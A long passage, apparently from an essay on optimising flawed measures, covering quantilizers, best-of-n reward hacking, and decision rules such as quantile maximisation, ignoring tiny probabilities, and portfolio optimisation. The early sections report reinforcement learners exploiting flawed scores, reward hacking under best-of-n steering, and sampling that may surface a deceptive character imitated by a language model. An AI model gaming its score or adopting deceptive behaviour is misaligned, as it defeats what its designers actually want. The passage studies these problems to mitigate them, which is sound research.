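Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as the base distribution. In each task, the score was a flawed measure of what the designer wanted, and a reinforcement learning program maximised it by exploiting the flaw.

| Task | Demonstrations | Score | What the maximiser did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car from a valley to a finish line | 901 | How far right the car is | Stayed on the right-hand hill |
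| Make a one-legged robot hop forward | 3,835 | How far it leans forward | Leaned forward and fell over |
| Play pinball without trapping the ball | 380 | Points in the game | Trapped the ball between two bumpers |

The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate only the top-scoring share q of the demonstrations. They achieved more true value than the maximiser in all three tasks. In the hopping task, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 also clearly beat a network that imitated all the demonstrations, though larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than plain imitation.

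These results don't match the theory closely. The guarantee applied only to pinball, where the score omitted a harm but no benefits, yet quantilizers did best at hopping. A shortage of data may partly explain this, since the top 1% contains about 38 demonstrations for hopping but only about four for pinball. Carey notes that in practice a quantilizer has only a sample from the base distribution and imitates the top share imperfectly.

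More recent experiments have tested soft best-of-n, which draws n options and picks one at random, with the probability of each rising exponentially with its score. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, used it to control a simulated robot arm in 60 task cases. At each step, a model proposed 75 short sequences of movements, and a simulator with deliberate errors predicted and scored their results. The table shows one of the better settings of soft best-of-n for each kind of error.

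| Error in the simulator | Safe completion, best of 75 | Safe completion, soft rule | Safety violations, best of 75 | Safety violations, soft rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 53.0% | 7.8% | 5.2% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 52.2% | 9.5% | 7.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 44.5% | 45.8% | 9.8% | 8.2% |

With no selection, the robot completed 43.8% of tasks safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%. Khattar and colleagues call the benefit of soft selection modest, and it may be smaller than it looks. Each figure comes from 600 runs, so a difference in safe completion has a standard error of about 3 percentage points if the runs are independent. They also tried four settings of the soft rule on the same tasks, so the optimizer's curse applies to the best setting.

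The experiment also shows that the n-fold limit can be far above the typical increase in risk. In one analysis, the selection rule rejected every movement that the simulator predicted to be unsafe. Increasing the number of candidates from 5 to 75 raised the limit on the probability of an unsafe choice fifteenfold, but the number of unsafe choices rose only 1.7-fold, from 95 to 161.

Other methods penalise suspicious options directly. *From Curiosity to Caution* lowers the scores of unfamiliar answers from a language model. In its tests, this penalty resisted over-optimisation better than three alternatives, including soft best-of-n and best-of-Poisson. Combining the penalty with those rules gave about the same stability as using it alone.

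*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a selection method that penalises the average factor by which selection raises the probability of the chosen answer. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n eventually became less accurate as n increased, but this method did not.

### Harmful options in the base distribution

How safe a quantilizer can be depends on its base distribution. If 1% of the options in that distribution are disastrous and have the highest scores, a 0.01-quantilizer picks a disaster every time. *Embedded Agency* compares quantilizing to picking a random apple from a large heap with one rotten apple in it, where the pick is very likely to be safe. The comparison assumes that the highest-scoring apples, the only ones a quantilizer picks from, are also numerous and mostly good.

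It can be hard to find a trustworthy base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests using a language model trained on human writing and asking it how a good person would do the task. The model might instead describe the plan of someone who only believes they are good. Selecting among many samples could also favour answers that no human would give, including ones from a deceptive character the model is imitating.

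A reader of that essay objected that the guarantee disappears if hidden costs have no limit, and the essay's author doubted that useful limits exist. Strictly, the guarantee needs a limit only on the average cost under the base distribution, not on the cost of each option. But very rare, very large costs can make up most of that average, and a sample of ordinary behaviour may contain none of them.

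Learning the base distribution from examples adds a risk. A program that imitates a trusted person gives some probability to actions the person would never take, because the examples don't rule them out. If one such action has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the highest score, a 0.001-quantilizer takes it every time.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines this problem for programs that are penalised for departing from a learned imitation. Such a penalty amounts to the instruction "Don't do anything [that you know] I would never do". The paper recommends a more pessimistic imitator that asks for help when it is unsure, which changes the instruction to "Don't do anything I might never do". In the extreme, this imitator might give every action a probability of zero, leaving the program with no permitted actions.

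The protection also depends on what counts as a separate option. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a choice between a correctly scored state worth just below 1 and a faulty state that scores 1 but is worth nothing. If one action leads to the correctly scored state and 99 lead to the faulty one, a program that picks randomly among high-scoring actions ends up in the faulty state 99% of the time, while a program that picks randomly between the two states ends up there half the time.

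Everitt and colleagues therefore apply the random choice to states. If at most 0.1% of states have false scores and good states are common, their program loses at most about 6% of the best possible value in the long run. This result assumes that the program can visit every state and stay in any state it chooses. Their version for more general problems requires too much data and computation to use in practice.

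Choosing at random helps here because a maximiser selects for the faulty states. If false scores occurred at random and were no higher than other scores, choosing at random would give no extra protection.

### Repeated choices

A risk that is acceptable once can become serious when repeated many times. In the example with 1,000 options, the 0.1-quantilizer has up to a 1% chance of picking the harmful one. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of picking it at least once can reach 63%, compared with about 10% for someone who imitates the base distribution.

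If the harms from separate choices simply add up, quantilizing each choice still multiplies the total expected harm by at most 1/q. The limit is much weaker if the harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular yes-or-no decisions in a row, and each is a coin toss under the base distribution, so the whole sequence has a probability of 1 in 1,024. A 0.5-quantilizer that makes each decision separately can double the probability of each one, so it might follow the disastrous sequence every time.

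Quantilizing whole sequences avoids this. A 0.5-quantilizer that ranks complete sequences of ten decisions can at most double the probability of the disaster, to 1 in 512. But it selects much less strongly on each decision. Suppose a program makes 100 unrelated decisions and the score is the sum of their percentiles. Choosing from the top 10% for each decision gives an average percentile of 95. Choosing from the top 10% of complete sequences gives an average of only about 55, because good and bad decisions largely cancel out within a sequence.

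*Quantilal Control for Finite MDPs* develops a version of this method for problems in which each choice affects later ones, and shows that a computer can find the policy in reasonable time. It assumes that the harm from each choice is independent of the other choices, so it doesn't cover a disaster that depends on a particular combination of them.

A program might decide to build or delegate to another program. A satisficer, which accepts anything good enough, might build a maximiser, since maximising is an effective way to reach a target. MIRI argues that a quantilizer would avoid this if such delegation is very unlikely under the base distribution. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its selection rule when it improves itself or builds new agents.

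### Good plans missing from the base distribution

The cap applies to good options as well as harmful ones. A quantilizer can never choose a plan that has a base probability of zero. If an excellent plan has a base probability of one in a million, a 0.1-quantilizer chooses it with a probability of at most one in 100,000. To choose it reliably, q would have to be about one in a million, which allows hidden harm to grow by a factor of a million.

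*Quantilizers and Generative Models* concludes from this trade-off that quantilizing adds little to the model that supplies the base distribution, since whatever makes quantilizing more powerful also makes it more dangerous. Quantilizing can also be slow, because finding one option in the top thousandth takes about 1,000 samples on average, and the same computing power might be better spent on a larger model. A commenter replied that the relevant comparison is with systems that don't start from a trusted distribution.

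Quantilizing can work even when successful plans are rare, as long as they are much more common than disastrous ones. If one plan in a million succeeds and one in a billion is disastrous, picking at random from the top millionth finds a successful plan almost every time, and the chance of disaster is at most 0.1%. If disasters are as common as successes, no choice of share can guarantee a good result.

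Huang and colleagues prove that a better selection rule cannot fully make up for a base distribution that rarely produces good answers. Suppose good answers make up a share s of what the base model produces, and the scores of ordinary answers are typically wrong by e (the root of the average squared error). When s is no more than 1/16, every rule that works from samples and scores can face a case in which its answer falls short of the good ones by at least

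e/(4√s)

If one answer in 100 is good and the typical error in the scores is 0.1, the shortfall can be as large as 0.25. If one in 400 is good, it can be as large as 0.5. Halving the error lowers this limit as much as making good answers four times as common.

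## Trimming outcomes and selecting on noisy scores

A quantilizer ranks plans by expected score, then cuts the list. Other rules make their cut before ranking, by leaving some of a plan's outcomes out of its score. Some search methods have a similar effect because they rank each plan by the result of a single trial.

Two plans illustrate both cases. A steady plan always yields 5. A gamble yields 10 one time in five and otherwise nothing, so it averages 2.

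### Choosing by a quantile

Rostek (2010), in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory*, studies a chooser who judges every plan by one quantile of its outcomes. The chooser fixes a number τ between 0 and 1 and picks the plan with the highest value of

Q(τ) = the smallest z such that the plan pays z or less with a probability of at least τ

The quantile at τ = 0.5 is the median. Every quantile of the steady plan is 5. The gamble's quantiles are 0 up to τ = 0.8 and 10 above it, so the chooser takes the steady plan when τ is 0.8 or less and the gamble when τ is higher.

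The chooser therefore goes from cautious to bold as τ rises. At τ = 0, the rule is the worst-case criterion, and at τ = 1 it picks the plan with the best possible outcome. Rostek offers intermediate values as more moderate alternatives, since someone who always planned for the worst would never invest or drive.

If the errors in the two-crop farmer's estimates are independent and normal, the farmer puts about 61% of the budget into the first crop when maximising the 10% quantile. The share is about 73% at the 25% quantile, and above roughly the 34% quantile the farmer plants only the first crop.

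The rule needs only a ranking of outcomes, so it works for outcomes like careers or letter grades, which have no natural numerical values. It also resists large errors in the estimated value of a single outcome. If someone overestimates the gamble's prize as 1,000 instead of 10, the gamble's estimated average rises from 2 to 200, but its median is still zero. However, a median maximiser would also ignore the prize if it really were 1,000.

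This resistance helps when people try to influence the result. In one of Rostek's examples, a planner asks citizens how dense a road network they want, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the planner uses the average answer, people gain by exaggerating. With ten citizens whose wishes are equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale, anyone who wants more than 0.55 does best to answer 1, and anyone who wants less than 0.45 does best to answer 0. Using the median answer instead removes the incentive to exaggerate.

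Rostek warns against using the quantile rule when the spread of outcomes matters, because it does not reward diversification. Suppose two crops each return 10% in 92% of years and lose 50% in the other 8%, and that they fail independently. The 10% quantile for a single crop is a return of 10%. If the farmer splits the budget equally, at least one crop fails in about 15% of years, and the 10% quantile falls to a loss of 20%. The quantile rule therefore ranks a single crop higher. The tail average over the worst tenth of years ranks the split higher, because its average loss is about 22%, compared with 38% for a single crop.

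### The median over one choice and over many

*Median utility rather than mean?* (Armstrong, 2015) suggests using the median in place of expected utility. One attraction is that the median is finite even for some gambles whose average is not. In the St Petersburg game, a player flips a coin until it lands heads and receives 2ⁿ dollars if that takes n flips. Each possible number of flips adds one dollar to the average (½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + …), so the average is infinite, while the median is only $2.

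The median maximiser also refuses "Pascal's mugging", in which a stranger asks for money and promises an enormous reward in return. A large enough promise can make the expected utility of paying positive, however small the chance that the stranger is telling the truth, but the median outcome of paying is still to lose the money.

But the rule can also make someone ignore serious risks. Suppose each car journey without a seat belt carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of a death that the belt would prevent, and a person makes 40,000 journeys. Without a belt, the lifetime chance of such a death is about 33%. The median outcome is survival either way, so a median maximiser would never bother to wear one.

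Armstrong calls this result ridiculous, but attributes it to considering seat belts in isolation. People face many other small risks, such as crossing the road without looking. If there are 200,000 risks of the same size, a median maximiser who chooses one policy for all of them takes precautions against about 131,000. The other 69,000 together carry a chance of death just below 50%. (Armstrong simply adds the probabilities, which gives a limit of 50,000 risks left without precautions.) The median maximiser takes most of the precautions an expected-utility maximiser would take, but still accepts nearly even odds of death.

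The two rules agree more closely when gains and losses add up over many choices. The median is never more than one standard deviation from the mean, and the standard deviation of a sum of independent gambles grows more slowly than the mean. Suppose someone can take a sure 3 or a 40% chance of 10. For a single choice, the sure 3 has the higher median, because the gamble's median is zero. Over 100 choices, the gambles' median total is 400, compared with 300 for the sure payments.

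A commenter on Armstrong's post objected that the median is insensitive to outliers. In the commenter's example, a policy could lead to one pony, two ponies, or the conversion of the universe into paperclips, and its median outcome is one pony.

Considering many decisions together doesn't always solve this problem. If a house fire would put the owner in the bottom half of possible lives with or without insurance, insurance can't raise the median, and a median maximiser won't pay for it. Maximising the median gives no reason to make a bad outcome less bad unless that moves it past the median.

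### Ignoring very small probabilities

A more limited change is to keep the average but leave out the least likely outcomes. Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, argues that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities involved. Otherwise, people who maximise expected utility in cases like the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging are very likely to end up needlessly poor and close to death.

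Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* compares two charities. The first saves one person for certain. The second has a probability of 10⁻²⁶ of saving 10²⁷ people, which is 10 lives on average. Someone who maximises the expected number of lives saved chooses the second, which will almost certainly save nobody. Someone who ignores such small probabilities chooses the first.

The second charity is also a fragile choice. If its true chance of success is 20 times smaller than the estimate, it saves only half a life on average. Nobody could detect an error of that size by observation, because under either probability the most likely result is that nothing happens.

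The simplest way to apply the rule is to assume that very unlikely outcomes won't occur and then maximise expected utility as usual. Ignoring outcomes less likely than 1 in 10,000 reduces the expected value of the St Petersburg game from infinity to about $13, because only the outcomes in which the game ends within 13 flips are likely enough to count.

### Arbitrary thresholds and redescribed outcomes

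Proposed thresholds vary enormously. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, his figure for the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day. A more recent suggestion is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which would make the St Petersburg game worth about $50. Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* lists the arbitrariness of the threshold among the main objections to rounding down. Another objection is that the principles of rational choice would change abruptly at the threshold.

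The rule also permits some gambles that are very unlikely to succeed. In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2020) imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further ticket he offers multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 swaps, the chance of living on is less than 1 in 10²¹.

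Someone who maximises expected years accepts every offer. If they ignored probabilities below 1 in 100,000, they would stop after 11,507 exchanges, with a ticket that works about once in 100,000 times. They would avoid the most extreme gamble but still almost certainly die. A higher threshold would stop the exchanges earlier, but would also make people ignore more of the ordinary risks they face.

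Another difficulty is that an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. Beckstead and Thomas point out that a year of happy life could count as one outcome or as a trillion outcomes of slightly different lengths, each too unlikely to matter. An online summary of Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* makes the same point about human extinction. Extinction by an asteroid on 4 January 2055 would fall below the threshold, but extinction by a pandemic this century could be above it.

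Pruss (2022) describes a lottery that pays a random whole number of dollars between −1 and some large N. Suppose there are 10 million equally likely amounts and we ignore any outcome with a probability below one in a million. The lottery pays about $5 million on average, but every amount falls below the threshold, so there are no outcomes left to evaluate.

One could instead ignore unlikely outcomes only until their combined probability reaches the threshold. But Pruss points out that this rule doesn't specify which outcomes to ignore first. Starting with the largest prizes lowers the lottery's value, and starting with the smallest raises it.

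Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists other problems with ignoring improbable states of the world. The chooser becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between risking a bad outcome and risking a much worse one. If the threshold is one in a million, the chooser sees no value in a free improvement that cuts the chance of a dam failure from one in 2 million to one in 20 million, or in a free evacuation plan for such a failure.

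### Trimming the tails

Beckstead and Thomas suggest a repair they call tail discounting. The chooser picks a threshold ε. An outcome is in the lower tail if the probability of getting it or something worse is at most ε, and in the upper tail if the probability of getting it or something better is at most ε. The chooser compares plans by the average of the outcomes between the tails, and uses the tails only to break ties.

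This works for Pruss's lottery. With a threshold of one in a million, the chooser sets aside the ten lowest and ten highest amounts, and the rest still average about $5 million. Splitting an outcome into many slightly different ones has little effect, because they stay next to each other in the ranking.

Trimming both tails removes rare disasters as well as rare prizes, whereas the tail average keeps the disasters. Someone worried about fragile plans could trim only the upper tail, which Beckstead and Thomas mention as an option for people who just want to avoid long shots. A tiny chance of a large enough loss could then still dominate the decision.

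Tail discounting still produces abrupt changes at the threshold. An option whose chance of improving 10⁸⁰ lives is just below the threshold is no better than one whose chance of improving a single life is just above it. A person who follows the rule will also still accept the devil's first 11,507 exchanges.

Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities either recommends gambles much like the ones it was meant to avoid or produces circular preferences. Preferences can become circular when the chooser divides up the possibilities afresh for every pair of plans. Suppose a lottery draws one of 2,000 tickets, and the chooser ignores any case with a probability below 1 in 1,000.

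| Plan | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Any other ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| B | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| C | $100,000 | $1 | $1 |

- Between A and B, tickets 1 and 2 form a single case with a probability of 1 in 1,000, which counts. A is worth $100 and B is worth $50, so the chooser prefers A.
- Between B and C, ticket 1 is a separate case and too unlikely to count. The chooser prefers B, because $50 is more than $1.
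- Between C and A, tickets 1 and 2 are separate cases, because C pays different amounts for them. The chooser ignores both and prefers C, because $1 is more than nothing.

Beckstead and Thomas show that the difficulty is more general. A theory that never ranks a tiny chance of a huge payoff above a certain good must either reject some trades that slightly lower the probability of a payoff in return for an arbitrarily large gain, or allow A to be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. A bounded utility function, like the one proposed for risk-averse AIs, rejects some of these trades without using a probability threshold. Kosonen regards the debate as unresolved, and notes that bounded utility can still favour long shots if the bound is very high.

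### Keeping the top scorers in a noisy trial

A search method can behave like a quantile rule without anyone intending it. The cross-entropy method is a common way of searching for good plans, for example in controlling machines. It repeats four steps:

1. Draw a sample of plans from a probability distribution.
2. Score each plan.
3. Keep a fixed top percentage and discard the rest.
4. Adjust the distribution so that it produces plans more like the survivors.

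If the scores are exact, the search moves towards better plans. But each score often comes from a single trial that involves luck. *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* (Goschin, Weinstein and Littman, 2013) shows that the method then maximises a quantile of the score instead of its average.

Suppose the first sample contains 500 steady plans and 500 gambles. The steady plans all score 5. About 100 of the gambles score 10, and the rest score 0. If the method keeps the top 10%, it keeps the lucky gambles. The next sample consists entirely of gambles, which score 2 on average, although half of the original plans scored 5 every time.

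If the method keeps a share s of the plans, each round multiplies the proportion of gambles by 0.2/s until one kind of plan takes over. Gambles therefore spread if s is below 20% and decline if it is above 20%. The table shows the expected results when each new sample copies the survivors in equal numbers.

| Share kept | Steady plans after one round | After two rounds | After three rounds | Average payoff after three rounds |
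|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.0 |
| 15% | 33% | 11% | 0% | 2.0 |
| 20% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 3.5 |
| 30% | 67% | 78% | 85% | 4.6 |
| 50% | 80% | 92% | 97% | 4.9 |

The switch at 20% matches Rostek's rule, under which a chooser prefers the gamble only when τ is above 0.8. Keeping the top 10% is like maximising a quantile near 0.9. Stricter selection therefore favours riskier options.

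Strict selection favours the gambles because their scores vary more, just as picking the highest estimate favoured the less precisely measured charities in titotal's simulation.

Goschin and colleagues offer a variant, Proportional CE, which maximises the average. It weights each plan in proportion to its score instead of treating all survivors equally. In the first sample, the steady plans have a total weight of 500 × 5 = 2,500 and the gambles have 100 × 10 = 1,000, so about 71% of the next sample is steady. After three rounds, about 94% is steady. They report that the variant can improve the quality of solutions in noisy test problems.

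Another remedy is to test each plan several times and rank the averages. With ten trials each, only about 0.6% of the gambles average more than 5. Steady plans would then make up about 94% of the top 10%, but the search would need ten times as many trials.

### When the copying is noisy

A lucky score helps a plan survive without changing it, but an error in copying the plan can ruin the copy. If small changes make a plan useless, copying errors will ruin many of its copies.

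Wilke, Wang and colleagues (2001) tested this in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest*, using small computer programs that copied themselves with occasional random changes. In each of 40 pairs of populations, one evolved at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two types competed at increasingly high mutation rates, the slower one won in all 12 pairs once the rate was high enough.

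The slower types were on lower but flatter peaks, where most mutations did little damage. For example, suppose type A copies itself 1.5 times as fast as type B, but 90% of mutations destroy A and only 30% destroy B. If a share m of copies contain a mutation, and the surviving mutants work as well as the original, the growth rates are

A: 1.5 × (1 − 0.9m)

B: 1 × (1 − 0.3m)

At m = 0.2, A grows faster than B, at 1.23 compared with 0.94. They grow equally fast at about m = 0.48. At m = 0.8, B grows faster, at 0.76 compared with 0.42.

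Strict truncation can cancel this advantage. Suppose 500 copies of each type appear at m = 0.8, and a breeder keeps the 100 that copy themselves fastest. About 140 copies of A and 380 of B still work. All 100 survivors are type A, because every working copy of A is faster than any copy of B. Copying errors favour robust plans only if selection depends on how many copies fail.

The protection also covers only the errors that occur during selection. A type that tolerates common mutations may still fail after a change it has never encountered, as the planned forests did when sparks fell in unexpected places.

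### Truncation in animal breeding

Animal breeders rank candidates by estimated breeding value, which predicts how good an animal will be as a parent. Breeding only from the top-ranked animals raises the average quickly. But relatives tend to have similar estimates, so a few families may supply most of the parents. Their descendants become more inbred, and the herd loses genetic variation that breeders need for later improvement.

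A standard formula in genetics roughly estimates the loss in each generation as a fraction 1/(8M) + 1/(8F) of the herd's genetic variation, where M males and F females are parents, mating is random and all parents have equal chances of having offspring. With 100 females and ten males, the loss is about 1.4% per generation. With two males, it is about 6.4%, and the herd loses nearly half of its variation in ten generations. Selecting close relatives increases the loss.

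Breeders can limit this by deciding how much each animal contributes instead of only whether it breeds. Fogg, Ortiz and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Optimal Contribution Selection*, start from an existing method that maximises

average estimated breeding value − (λ/2) × average relatedness of the parents

where the contributions serve as weights and λ sets the importance of avoiding inbreeding. This has the same form as Markowitz's mean-variance rule, with genetic relatedness in place of the correlation between investments.

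The existing method treats the estimated breeding values as exact. Fogg and colleagues protect against errors by subtracting κ times the standard error of the weighted average. This is the worst-case criterion with a round uncertainty set, and κ controls its size. The errors can be correlated, as they often are for relatives.

Their example has one female, who must supply half the next generation's genes, and two unrelated males, who share the other half. The first male's estimated value is 1, with a standard error of ⅓, and the second's is 2, with a standard error of 2. The table compares the two methods for λ = 0.1 and κ = 1.

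| | Ignoring errors | Allowing for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of the first male | 0% | 33.6% |
| Contribution of the second male | 50% | 16.4% |
| Average estimated breeding value | 1.50 | 1.16 |
| Worst-case score | 0.36 | 0.54 |

(Fogg and colleagues give −0.025 as the worst case for the first plan. That figure combines the worst values of the second male and the female, which their round set doesn't allow at the same time.)

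The robust plan raises the worst-case score but lowers the expected breeding value by about 22%. If the breeding model is right, this loss is real, because estimated breeding values already include shrinkage. The robust plan also helps preserve diversity by using both males, but it uses both only because their estimates differ in precision. If the second male's estimate were as precise as the first's, the breeder would use only the second male at these settings. To protect diversity reliably, the breeder has to give more weight to relatedness by raising λ.

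## How the criteria have compared in practice

Investment researchers have tested the mean-variance rule for decades by applying it to past prices and checking what each portfolio earned afterwards. In other fields, researchers rely more on simulations to compare criteria.

### How a small error becomes a large bet

A farmer can put at most the whole budget into one crop. An investor can go further by selling an asset short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. The investor can then put the proceeds into another asset, so one asset's weight in the portfolio can exceed 100% while another's is negative.

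Suppose two assets each have a standard deviation of 20% a year, with a correlation of 0.95 between them. The investor expects the first to return 8% and the second 7%, both measured above a safe interest rate. The mix with the highest expected return per unit of standard deviation gives the first asset a weight of

w = ½ + [(1 + r) / (2(1 − r))] × (m₁ − m₂)/(m₁ + m₂)

where r is the correlation and m₁ and m₂ are the expected returns. An investor who follows the mean-variance rule, and can borrow and lend at the safe rate, chooses this mix at any level of risk aversion. Risk aversion only affects how much of the mix to hold.

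Here w is 0.5 + 19.5 × 1/15 = 1.8, so the weights are 180% and −80%. If the investor expected 7% from both assets, the weights would be 50% each. With a correlation of zero, the same one-point difference in expected return would change the weights only to 53% and 47%.

The high correlation has this effect because the two assets nearly always rise and fall together. The gap between their returns has a standard deviation of only 6.3%, so a one-point advantage looks like a fairly safe profit, and the rule takes a large position to exploit it. But an estimate of that advantage from ten years of records would have a standard error of 2 points, so it would be off by a point or more about 62% of the time.

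The table shows the Sharpe ratio (return above the safe rate divided by standard deviation) for three portfolios. The middle portfolio is the best available to an investor who expects returns of 8% and 7% but cannot sell short.

| True returns | 180% and −80% | 100% and 0% | 50% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% and 7% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| 7% and 7% | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 7% and 8% | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.38 |

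The optimised portfolio gains 0.03 over equal shares if the estimates are right, but loses 0.09 if the two returns are swapped. A ban on short selling gives up little of the gain and avoids most of the loss.

DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal's *1/N* (2006) gives a more extreme example. Two assets are identical, with true returns of 8% and a correlation of 0.99, but the investor estimates the first asset's return at 9%. The rule then gives weights of 635% for the first asset and −535% for the second.

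In *The Markowitz Optimization Enigma*, Michaud (1989) described the main problem with mean-variance optimisation as its tendency to maximise the effects of input errors. Without constraints, the method could do worse than dividing the money equally among the assets. Michaud still considered it better than many informal methods, because it uses information efficiently and can take a client's constraints into account. He proposed adjusting the inputs carefully and adding constraints based on investment judgement.

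In 2006 Mark Kritzman used two examples to argue that the charge of error maximisation against optimisers was hype. Michaud (2019) tested both by simulation in *Comment on: Kritzman, M. 2006, "Are Optimizers Error Maximizers?"*. In the first example, with eight country indices that had nearly identical expected returns, the best portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.37. Portfolios optimised on 60 months of simulated returns averaged 0.30, compared with 0.35 for an equally weighted portfolio. In the second, with four indices that had very different expected returns, optimised and equally weighted portfolios did about equally well.

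Michaud has a commercial interest in this argument because he is chief executive of New Frontier Advisors, which sells a competing method. The comment cites "Michaud optimization" as an example of a better approach. However, researchers without that interest have also found that equal shares are hard to beat.

### Equal shares against fourteen models

In the best-known study, *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification*, DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal (2009) compared 14 models against equal shares on seven sets of monthly returns. In the main test, they estimated each portfolio from the previous 120 months, recorded its return in the following month, then moved forward a month and repeated the process.

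The models included the plain mean-variance rule and many attempts to improve it. Some used shrinkage, some banned short selling, and some minimised variance without using expected returns. None was consistently better than an equal split across assets on the Sharpe ratio, the certainty equivalent or turnover, which is the amount of trading a strategy requires.

In the 2006 draft, the model that minimised variance without short selling had the best Sharpe ratios, but its advantage over equal shares was not statistically significant in any of the seven datasets. The draft's stated purpose was to set a benchmark, not to recommend equal shares.

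DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that the plain mean-variance rule would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal shares with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50. Investors typically use five or ten years of data.

A simplified calculation gives similar figures. Suppose the investor knows all the variances and correlations and estimates only the expected returns, using M months of data on N assets. Errors in the estimates lower the average mean-variance score by N/(2gM), where g is risk aversion. If S is the Sharpe ratio of the best possible portfolio and E is that of equal shares, perfect information would raise the score by (S² − E²)/(2g). Optimising therefore wins on average when

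M > N/(S² − E²)

If the monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.15 for the best portfolio and 0.12 for equal shares, S² − E² is 0.0081, and the rule needs about 370 months for three assets, 3,090 for 25 and 6,170 for 50. If the best portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.30, the rule would need about 330 months for 25 assets.

This agrees with the draft's conditions under which optimising should win: the data cover a long period, there are few assets, and the best portfolio is much better than equal shares. The draft also concludes that errors in expected returns do far more damage than errors in variances and correlations.

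### The replies

Kirby and Ostdiek (2012), in *It's All in the Timing*, attribute much of this result to the research design, which focused on portfolios with large estimation errors and extreme turnover. They found that mean-variance optimisation often beat equal shares before trading costs, but the cost of turnover could remove the advantage. They also propose two methods that trade less, both of which outperformed equal shares. Volatility timing moves money towards assets whose returns have been steadier, and reward-to-risk timing also takes average returns into account.

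Kritzman, Page and Turkington (2010), in *In Defense of Optimization*, blame optimisation's poor results on expected returns estimated from short, recent samples, which are often implausible. For example, an asset with an expected return of 7% and a standard deviation of 20% has about a 22% chance of a negative average return over five years. An optimiser using that negative average would treat the asset as one to sell short. Kritzman and colleagues report that optimised portfolios usually beat equal shares even with simple inputs, if these are reasonable.

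Kritzman, Page and Turkington defended this position again in *In Defense of Optimization* (2025), an article on the website of State Street, a large financial company. Like Michaud, State Street has a commercial interest in the debate.

Allen, Lizieri and Satchell's *In Defense of Portfolio Optimization* (2019) considers investors who can forecast returns a little. These investors gained substantially from the mean-variance rule, and gained more when they considered more assets. DeMiguel and colleagues found that adding assets had the opposite effect, because their models relied on past averages. Each new asset mainly adds another error unless the investor has some forecasting skill, in which case it also adds an opportunity.

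The two sides agree more than the titles of their papers suggest, since both regard expected returns estimated from a few years of data as unreliable. They disagree about how often investors have better estimates.

Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the original test with data up to 2023, including the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic. They also added a strategy that gives each asset an equal share of the portfolio's risk rather than an equal share of its money. The table shows monthly Sharpe ratios. Every column of ratios except the first is based on later returns, after trading costs.

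| Dataset | Assets | Mean-variance, judged on the data used to choose it | Mean-variance, later returns | Equal shares | Equal risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sectors | 11 | 0.49 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| US industries | 11 | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Countries | 9 | 0.27 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| US market and two factor portfolios | 3 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Shares grouped by size and value, and the market | 21 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
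| The same groups, the market and three factor portfolios | 24 | 0.69 | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

The mean-variance rule scored best in every dataset when judged on the data used to choose the portfolio. On later returns, it did worse than equal shares in four datasets and better in two. Only the shortfall in the industry data and the gain in the last dataset were statistically significant. In the industry data, equal shares had a certainty equivalent of 0.84% a month, while the mean-variance rule's was −142%, which implies that it took enormous positions.

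No strategy beat equal shares in every dataset and on every measure, even with longer estimation periods or less frequent trading. But more strategies beat equal shares in some comparisons than in the original study. Gelmini and Uberti attribute this to more volatile markets.

When 13 strategies were each compared with equal shares on six datasets, the strategy had a significantly higher Sharpe ratio in 22 of the 78 comparisons, at the 10% level. If every strategy were exactly as good as equal shares, chance would produce about eight such results. Some of the advantages are therefore probably real, but 14 of the 22 come from the last two datasets in the table, which largely contain the same stocks. An investor would also have needed to know in advance which strategy suited which dataset.

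### Averaging, pessimism and optimism

Many other decisions also rely on limited records. A shop, for example, might use 30 past days of demand to decide how much stock to order. The plain approach picks the order with the highest average profit over those days. A worst-case approach gives more weight to the days when the chosen order does badly, and a best-case approach to the days when it does well.

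Gotoh, Kim and Lim (2021), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Beating SAA Out-of-Sample*, compare these approaches. ("SAA", or sample average approximation, is the plain approach.) With n records Y₁ to Yₙ, the worst-case version chooses the plan x that maximises

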